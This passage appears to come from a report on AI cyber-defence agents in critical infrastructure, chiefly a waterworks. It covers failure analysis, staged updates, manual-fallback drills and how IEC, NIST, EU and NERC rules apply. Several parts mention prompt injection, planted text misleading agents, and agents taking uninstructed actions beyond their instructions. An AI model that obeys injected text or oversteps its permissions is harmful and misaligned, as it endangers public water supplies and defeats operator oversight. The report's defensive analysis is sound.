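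Replaying the decision is more informative. Suppose an agent at a waterworks recommends slowing a pump, the operator agrees, and a tank runs low. Engineers run the same model on the same inputs 20 times, and it recommends slowing the pump in 14 runs. When they remove one maintenance note that wrongly listed the tank as out of service, it does so in only 1 of 20 runs. The note was therefore very probably a major cause of the recommendation.

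Investigators should examine the operator's decision just as closely, including what the screen showed, how many other requests were waiting and whether the operator could see the true tank level. If they conclude only that the operator approved the request, the next operator will probably approve a similar one.

### One update at many sites

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, part of the program was set up to receive 21 input values, but another part supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read outside its permitted memory and crashed. Because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed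 operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already received it crashed each time they started and couldn't receive the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. A defensive product with deep access and fast automatic updates did this damage without any attacker, and a defensive agent could have both features.

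Faults that hit many sites at once are worse than the same number spread over time. Suppose 100 waterworks each have a 1% chance a year of losing their agent to a faulty update. If the faults are independent, about one waterworks loses its agent each year, and its neighbours can lend it technicians. If all 100 install the same update on the same morning, the average is still one loss a year, but about once a century all 100 lose their agents together and none has technicians to spare.

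Buying from different suppliers doesn't necessarily solve this, because their agents may run on the same model. Two waterworks could buy agents from competing companies and still have both agents make the same mistake, or be misled by the same planted text, on the same day. A buyer should ask which model an agent uses, where it runs and which other services it needs.

Staged updates limit the damage from a faulty update. The supplier could update one volunteer site, wait a day, update ten more and wait a week before updating the rest. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that in November 2026 an alliance of infrastructure companies urged careful testing and staged rollouts because the volume of upgrades is growing. If an update closes a security flaw, however, staging leaves the last sites exposed for longer. A plant can accept a shorter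 wait in an emergency, but it should still be able to refuse or reverse the update. Its agent should never update at the same time as the fallback.

### When a model is withdrawn

A developer can also withdraw a model that still works. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In February 2026 it retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its API, less than four months after announcing the date, and programs that still requested the model stopped getting answers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same month but initially kept it available through its API.

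The pauses later that year were different. OpenAI suspended some training in August and more in September, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which no customer had yet received. Its September announcement also covered "inference with tool-use" (in effect, running agents) for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported this as a pause in training, not a loss of service. The wording still matters to operators, because the same pause applied to customers would stop their agents.

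Customers can lose access for commercial reasons too. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, about eleven weeks later.

Sixty days or eleven weeks is enough notice for changing a chatbot but short for a utility, whose new agent couldn't take pre-authorised actions until staff had retested it. The contract should require longer notice and continued access to the old version, which investigators may also need to replay a decision. Customers who lack the bargaining power to get these terms should give the agent only work that they can do without.

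### Hosted models and local ones

A hosted model runs in the supplier's data centre, and the supplier can improve it, change it or switch it off. A local model runs on the plant's own computers. If it is an open-weight model, it keeps working for as long as the plant has the files and a computer to run them on.

In the tests described earlier, local models did far worse than the best hosted ones at building predictive models and resisting injections, but a narrow task may not need the best model. An agent that fills in a form from a log entry could run locally. A hosted model could help engineers plan next year's maintenance, since that work can wait a day if the connection fails.

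It is harder to decide where to run an agent that contains intruders. When a utility discovers an attack, one of its first steps may be to disconnect from the internet, which would cut off a hosted agent just when it is most needed. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site or without a continuous connection, and to keep control over when its AI features are on. For this task, the weaker local model may be the better choice if it has few powers and passes the same tests.

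A plant that runs its agent locally still depends on someone to maintain the computers and fix security flaws. Thousands of sites may also copy the same open model, with the same weakness. In the SANS Institute's main 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. A local agent that only one engineer understands would add to that problem.

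### Rehearsing the fallback

The SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) found that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A week after those results were presented, OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* cited the figure. That report, published on 17 November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, was The IT Nerd's source for the figure.

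SANS surveyed 696 practitioners and asked about safe production without central SCADA or distributed control, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Besides the 15%, another 34% were partially capable, and 40% did not know. The last figure may be the most worrying, because these organisations can't plan around a limit they haven't measured.

Their leaders were more confident. Every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if office IT failed completely, and 62% expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. However, the two groups answered different questions, as a plant can lose its office IT without losing its control system, and SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller. Despite their confidence, only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests. They required enterprise IT security staff to take part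 in 83% of their discussion exercises, but required plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%, even though the operators would have to run the plant.

A 2023 SANS Institute survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running engineering systems in a reduced or manual mode. Having a plan is a much lower bar than lasting two days, so the later figure of 15% doesn't show a decline. Even 48 hours may not be long enough. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), nearly 20% of incidents took more than a month to fix, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) mentions a shutdown that lasted a year.

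A waterworks can calculate whether it has enough staff to run without its central system. Suppose it has 12 pumping stations, and each needs a technician day and night while the system is off. Covering 48 hours in 12-hour shifts takes 48 shifts. If the company has 20 trained people who can each work two shifts in that time, it can cover only 40. If one technician can look after two neighbouring stations, it needs only 24. Even then, a 30-day month would take 360 shifts, or 18 for each person, assuming nobody is ill or on holiday.

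The drill should have two parts, since losing the agent is a much smaller problem than losing the control system. The supervisor switches off the agent for a few hours once a month, on a different shift each time, and leaves the conventional automation running. Staff sort the alerts and plan the work themselves. This also gives them some of the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended for every shift.

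Once a year, the waterworks also disconnects one pumping station from the central system and runs it by hand. It chooses a day when the tank is full and a second station can supply the district, and keeps the chlorine protection on throughout. The technicians use printed procedures and local gauges, and report by radio. An observer records how long they take to gain control, how far the tank level strays, and every time someone needs a password, a phone number or a colleague who isn't there. If the chlorine or the tank level reaches a preset limit, the observer ends the drill and reconnects the station.

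The first drill might last two hours. Later ones might last a whole night and include a shift change, because people lose track of which valves they have moved during the handover. Among organisations in the SANS survey that fully included OT in their recovery plans and tested them at least annually, 46% expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Those are predictions, and organisations that hold drills are probably better run in other ways. A waterworks can get its own figure by timing its technicians during an overnight drill.

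## What standards and laws require, and what they leave out

Suppose a waterworks wants one agent that can change the speed of a supply pump within set limits and disconnect the pump's controller from the network when it detects an intruder. No law or finished international standard seems to deal specifically with such an agent, but many older rules for control systems, machinery and safety equipment apply to it.

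A law binds the people and companies it covers. A standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, and a draft is not binding. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that current international AI standards are broadly aimed at IT. Because these standards hardly cover plants, an operator has to combine them with plant standards, which hardly cover AI.

### Zones, conduits and the agent's account

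IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It is voluntary, though buyers often write it into contracts. The operator divides a site into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and lists the conduits, or connections, between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with large resources). CISA's 2026 guide to OT security also prioritises zones and conduits (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*).

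At the waterworks, the agent would run in a business zone and the pump's controller in an OT zone. The conduit between them would carry only pump speeds and isolation requests. From security level 2, IEC 62443 requires the control system to identify software as well as people and limit what each may do. From level 3, each program needs its own identity, so two agents couldn't share a key. At level 4, the system must also support dual approval of actions that could seriously affect the process. The standard doesn't specify whether an agent could be one of the two approvers, and an operator should assume it can't.

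The most useful rule for this agent is that security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. Essential functions include safety functions, control of the process and the operators' ability to see and operate the equipment. So if isolating the controller would blank the control-room screen, engineers have to assess that loss beforehand. The table of connections that a guard needs would be a good place to record the assessment.

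The IEC 62443 standards cover verifying who sends a command and whether that sender is allowed to send it. A hijacked agent can pass both checks. The standards don't specify how well an agent must resist instructions hidden in a log, so an operator who meets every requirement still needs to test separately for prompt injection.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private operators, and most of its work on agents is unfinished. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out plans for voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research into agent identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) still expects such work to influence what buyers and regulators ask for. Pillsbury also reports that NIST invited the finance, healthcare and education sectors to its first listening sessions, but not power, water or manufacturing.

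NIST's work on agent identity is still at the concept paper stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how existing identity standards could apply to agents and whether a demonstration project would help. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments.

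NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume on agents last of five, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. Drafts of the first two volumes were due by the end of June 2026, but in October NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. The outline might help a plant protect a model that forecasts pump failures, but such a model can't isolate systems the way a cyber defence agent can.

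NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, is a preliminary draft that applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* gives the draft's status as "reviewing comments". Even a final version would probably be more useful to a utility as a checklist than as a test, because the framework describes outcomes and leaves the operator to decide how to reach them.

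The closest match to the waterworks' agent is a planned risk profile for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, give agents for autonomous incident response as their first example, provided they have "tested, evaluated, validated, and verified guardrails". They also want the profile to cover predictable behaviour and safe failure, and to help operators tell suppliers what they require. But their two-page concept note from April doesn't specify how to verify a guardrail. NIST is also revising its guide to OT security, and Jamison (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update*, reports that the new edition would add guidance on AI.

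In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA finished and published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though operators can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the advice on restarting an agent after an incident. Staff should confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work, then check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A waterworks could adopt this advice almost unchanged.

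### Functional safety and robots

IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industry, IEC 61511, are also voluntary standards, but in practice they can be hard to ignore. US workplace safety inspectors, for example, accept IEC 61511 as good engineering practice for plants with highly hazardous chemicals, and a company that uses another method has to show that the method is adequate.

Neither standard offers a way to certify the agent, but both affect the equipment around it. If running a pump too fast could burst a water main, engineers have to treat the agent as a possible cause and decide whether the pump needs a separate pressure cut-out. If it does, the cut-out needs a safety integrity level (the grade for how rarely it may fail), whatever model the agent uses.

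IEC 61511 also allows staff to bypass a safety function while the plant keeps running only if other measures provide enough protection in the meantime. If an agent isolates a controller and this cuts off a chlorine alarm, the agent has bypassed the alarm, even if it logs the action as a successful cyber defence. The waterworks should therefore require the same analysis for the agent's action as for an engineer's.

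The international bodies are slowly adding AI documents to these standards. The TS 22440 series on AI and functional safety was still in draft in spring 2026.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, would apply if the agent directed a robot arm instead of a pump. Its 2025 edition gives more detailed requirements for safety functions and covers cybersecurity where an attack could make the robot dangerous. When a person entering a robot's cell triggers a protective stop, someone generally has to reset it deliberately from outside the cell. Allowing an agent to send the reset would defeat the purpose of this rule. The standard has much less bearing on how a program chooses the robot's next job, as long as the safety functions work independently of that program.

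### European law after the Omnibus

The EU AI Act is law, but its main duties for high-risk systems haven't started. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready.

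Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It's unclear whether the waterworks' agent is a safety component. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe these components as directly protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function, and give a water-pressure monitor as an example. Ordinary pump control doesn't fit this description well. But the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a wrong pump speed could do that.

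The recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only isolated controllers would therefore probably not count as high-risk, even though cutting the wrong connection could disable a chlorine alarm. The combined agent can't rely on this exclusion, because it also runs a pump. The waterworks could split it into two agents with separate accounts, which would be good security practice. But the waterworks would then have fewer legal duties for the isolating agent, which could do just as much harm as before.

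The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component" for products. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, AI that only assists users or optimises performance won't automatically be high-risk, as long as its failure creates no health or safety risk. A company selling an energy-saving pump controller could use this exception only if it could show that running the pump at the wrong speed creates no such risk.

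Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk agent must manage risks throughout the agent's life and test it against thresholds set in advance. The agent must keep automatic logs, and a person must be able to stop it in a safe state. The provider must also declare how accurate the agent is, but the Act sets no minimum. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. A system loses this grace period if its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model should arguably count as such a change, since most of the agent's behaviour comes from the model.

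The EU regulates machinery under a separate law, the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and also covers software sold as a safety component. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that under the Omnibus, manufacturers won't have to assess a machine under both this regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

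Until then, the regulation's existing text applies. A control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must never take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and behave this way. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of self-evolving systems as the pivotal issue, but the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A language model whose parameters stay fixed might not meet that description, even if its supplier replaces it every few months.

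### Grid and water rules in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system (large power stations and the high-voltage grid). In the United States, penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. The cybersecurity standards classify computers by how their failure would affect the grid, regardless of the software they run. A computer counts as critical if its loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes.

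These rules don't cover the waterworks, but they could cover an identical agent for the cooling pumps of a large power station. For the more important sites, they require a defended network boundary and records of the software on each device. Staff have to check the effect on security controls before and after changing that software. A model in a supplier's data centre can change without any change to those records, so staff might never do the check.

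Some of the rules assume a human user. For instance, the requirement for multi-factor login applies to remote sessions that a person starts, but an agent's session is a connection between machines. Operators must also be able to see and cut off active remote connections from suppliers, whether a person or a machine starts them, which gives operators a way to stop a hosted agent. NERC also requires certified people in the control rooms that run the transmission grid. An agent that advised them would fit this rule easily, but if an agent switched lines by itself, it would be unclear whether a certified person was still doing the job.

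US water utilities have no equivalent. A 2018 law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, and prepare an emergency plan. The law doesn't specify how to divide a network or control a program's access. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states inspect water utilities' cybersecurity, but withdrew the policy after several states and water associations sued. A US water utility could therefore install the agent with almost no specific legal limits on its design.

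### Who is responsible for a mistake

Usually a developer trains the model, an integrator builds it into an agent and connects it to the plant, and an operator runs it. IEC 62443 has a similar division, with separate parts for product suppliers, service providers and site owners. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define everyone's role before deployment. They also want suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

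Under the AI Act, the integrator who sells the agent under its own name is normally the provider and has most of the duties. The operator is the deployer and must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. The developer of a general-purpose model must give the integrator technical information, but isn't automatically responsible for every agent built on the model.

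An operator can become the provider without intending to. If the waterworks builds its own agent from a commercial model, it is both provider and deployer. It can also become the provider if it buys an alert-sorting assistant and connects it to a pump, since this may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for anyone who modifies a machine so much that it creates a new hazard and needs new protection.

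A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective agent, and possibly from the maker of a defective component, without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover damage to equipment that a company uses only for business. If an agent wrecks a pump at a waterworks, the waterworks has to rely on its contract with the software supplier, and such contracts commonly cap what the supplier will pay.

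Suppose the agent isolates the controller, the chlorine alarm stops working and people fall ill. The integrator may be at fault if its gateway accepted a request it should have rejected. The developer may be at fault if it knew that a new version often misread such logs and told nobody. But the waterworks connected the agent to equipment that it knew better than either company, so it will probably have to answer for the harm first. Under NERC's rules, the grid company likewise remains responsible to the regulator, even if a supplier caused the violation.

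### The same agent under each rule

The table shows how the main rules treat the agent's two powers.

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Changing the pump's speed | Isolating the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary standard | The agent needs its own account and only the necessary commands | Safety, control and operators' view must survive, unless a risk assessment supports the loss |
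| IEC 61511 | Voluntary standard that some regulators accept as good practice | Engineers must analyse any new hazard | Cutting off a safety function is a bypass and needs other protection |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary and mostly unfinished | No specific limits | No specific limits |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Possibly high-risk | Probably not high-risk if it is the agent's only job |
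| EU Machinery Regulation | Law that applies from 20 January 2027 | Relevant if the agent is part of the machine or substantially modifies it | Relevant if the machine's safety depends on the connection |
| NERC standards | Mandatory, but only for the bulk power system | Relevant to a pump at a large power station | The same |

The rules overlap most in record-keeping. The AI Act requires operators to keep logs for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires one year for data on safety software's decisions and five years for records of which versions were installed. An operator can satisfy both by keeping one complete log for five years.

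Security rules and functional safety rules conflict over updates. Security rules push operators to install fixes quickly. NERC, for example, gives the more important sites 35 days to assess a security patch and another 35 to install it or plan another way to reduce the risk. Functional safety rules require operators to analyse each change that could affect a safety function and then run new tests. If a model update closes a security hole but also changes how the agent runs the pump, the waterworks can't properly analyse, test and install it in a day. It could switch the agent to advisory authority until the tests are complete, which reduces the security risk without putting an untested model in charge of the pump.

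A less obvious gap in incident reporting concerns prompt injection. The October practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so they have to be handled as ordinary cyberattacks. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion. He also objects that the list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company has an interest in the matter, but records of their use are valuable because the agent doesn't write them.

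An agent can also fail without being attacked or breaking policy, for example if it mistakes a contractor for an intruder and isolates the controller within its permissions. The AI Act requires a report within two days of a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but a town's water outage that ends the next morning may not qualify. EU cybersecurity law requires larger water suppliers to give an early warning of an incident within 24 hours, but only if the disruption is severe enough. Yet other waterworks most need to know about needless isolations, because these are likely to be the most common failures.

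### Would early standards freeze poor practice?

There is a reasonable case for waiting. International standards take years to write, and the current edition of IEC 61508 is 16 years old. A 2024 standard for agents might have required a prompt injection defence that adaptive attackers later got past. Plants would have spent money on a weak defence, and suppliers could have pointed to their certificates when customers asked for something better. Large suppliers might also write the rules around their own products.

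Waiting for standards also carries risks. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* warns that without them, suppliers will build incompatible agents, and there will be gaps in audits and in the division of liability. Meanwhile, operators will keep installing agents. A small water utility can't design its own test programme, so without a standard it will probably accept whatever evidence the supplier offers.

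The argument against waiting is that a standard can specify evidence instead of a design. It could require a supplier to report how many unsafe requests passed the guard in a stated number of independent trials, including trials with attacks that adapt to the defences. A better defence would then improve the score without any change to the standard. Some requirements also depend little on the state of AI, such as giving each agent a separate identity and having a way to stop it that does not rely on the agent itself.

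NIST is already trying a more flexible process for agent identity, publishing material and reviewing comments continuously instead of in fixed rounds. This suits guidance better than certification, because a plant needs to know which version it has to meet. The best compromise is probably to standardise failure reporting and basic controls now, with a fixed review date, and to leave numerical limits until there are enough results to justify them. The table lists what such a standard would eventually have to specify. The ratings are judgements of the documents above as a group, including those that are voluntary or not yet in force.

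| Subject | What the standard would have to specify | What exists now | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The authority for each action, its limits, the number allowed in a period and what happens if nobody answers | Access rules in IEC 62443; a defined task and movement space in the Machinery Regulation | Partly covered |
| Failure measure | Harmful requests per action and the share the guard lets through, each with an upper bound | Failure rates for safety equipment; a duty to declare accuracy in the AI Act, without a minimum | Missing |
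| Test conditions | The number of independent trials, checks of the simulator, adaptive attacks and time in shadow mode | General duties to test, but no conditions for agents in plants | Missing |
| Identity | A separate identity for each agent, and a record of the person it acts for | Separate identities for software in IEC 62443; NIST's concept paper on agents | Partly covered |
| Logging | Inputs, versions, refused requests, approvals and the physical result, beyond the agent's reach | Logging duties in IEC 62443 and EU law; records of refused actions in the October practices | Covered, but across several documents |
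| Retesting after updates | Which tests to repeat when the model, its instructions or its tools change, including changes at a supplier | Analysis of changes under IEC 61511 and NERC's rules; no clear rule for hosted models | Partly covered |
| Stopping | Who can stop the agent, how fast, what happens to queued commands and which controller takes over | A stop in a safe state under the AI Act; NERC's rule on cutting suppliers' connections | Partly covered |
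| Incident reporting | Reports of harmful actions, near-misses and needless actions within the agent's permissions | Deadlines for serious incidents; voluntary reports of near-misses | Partly covered |
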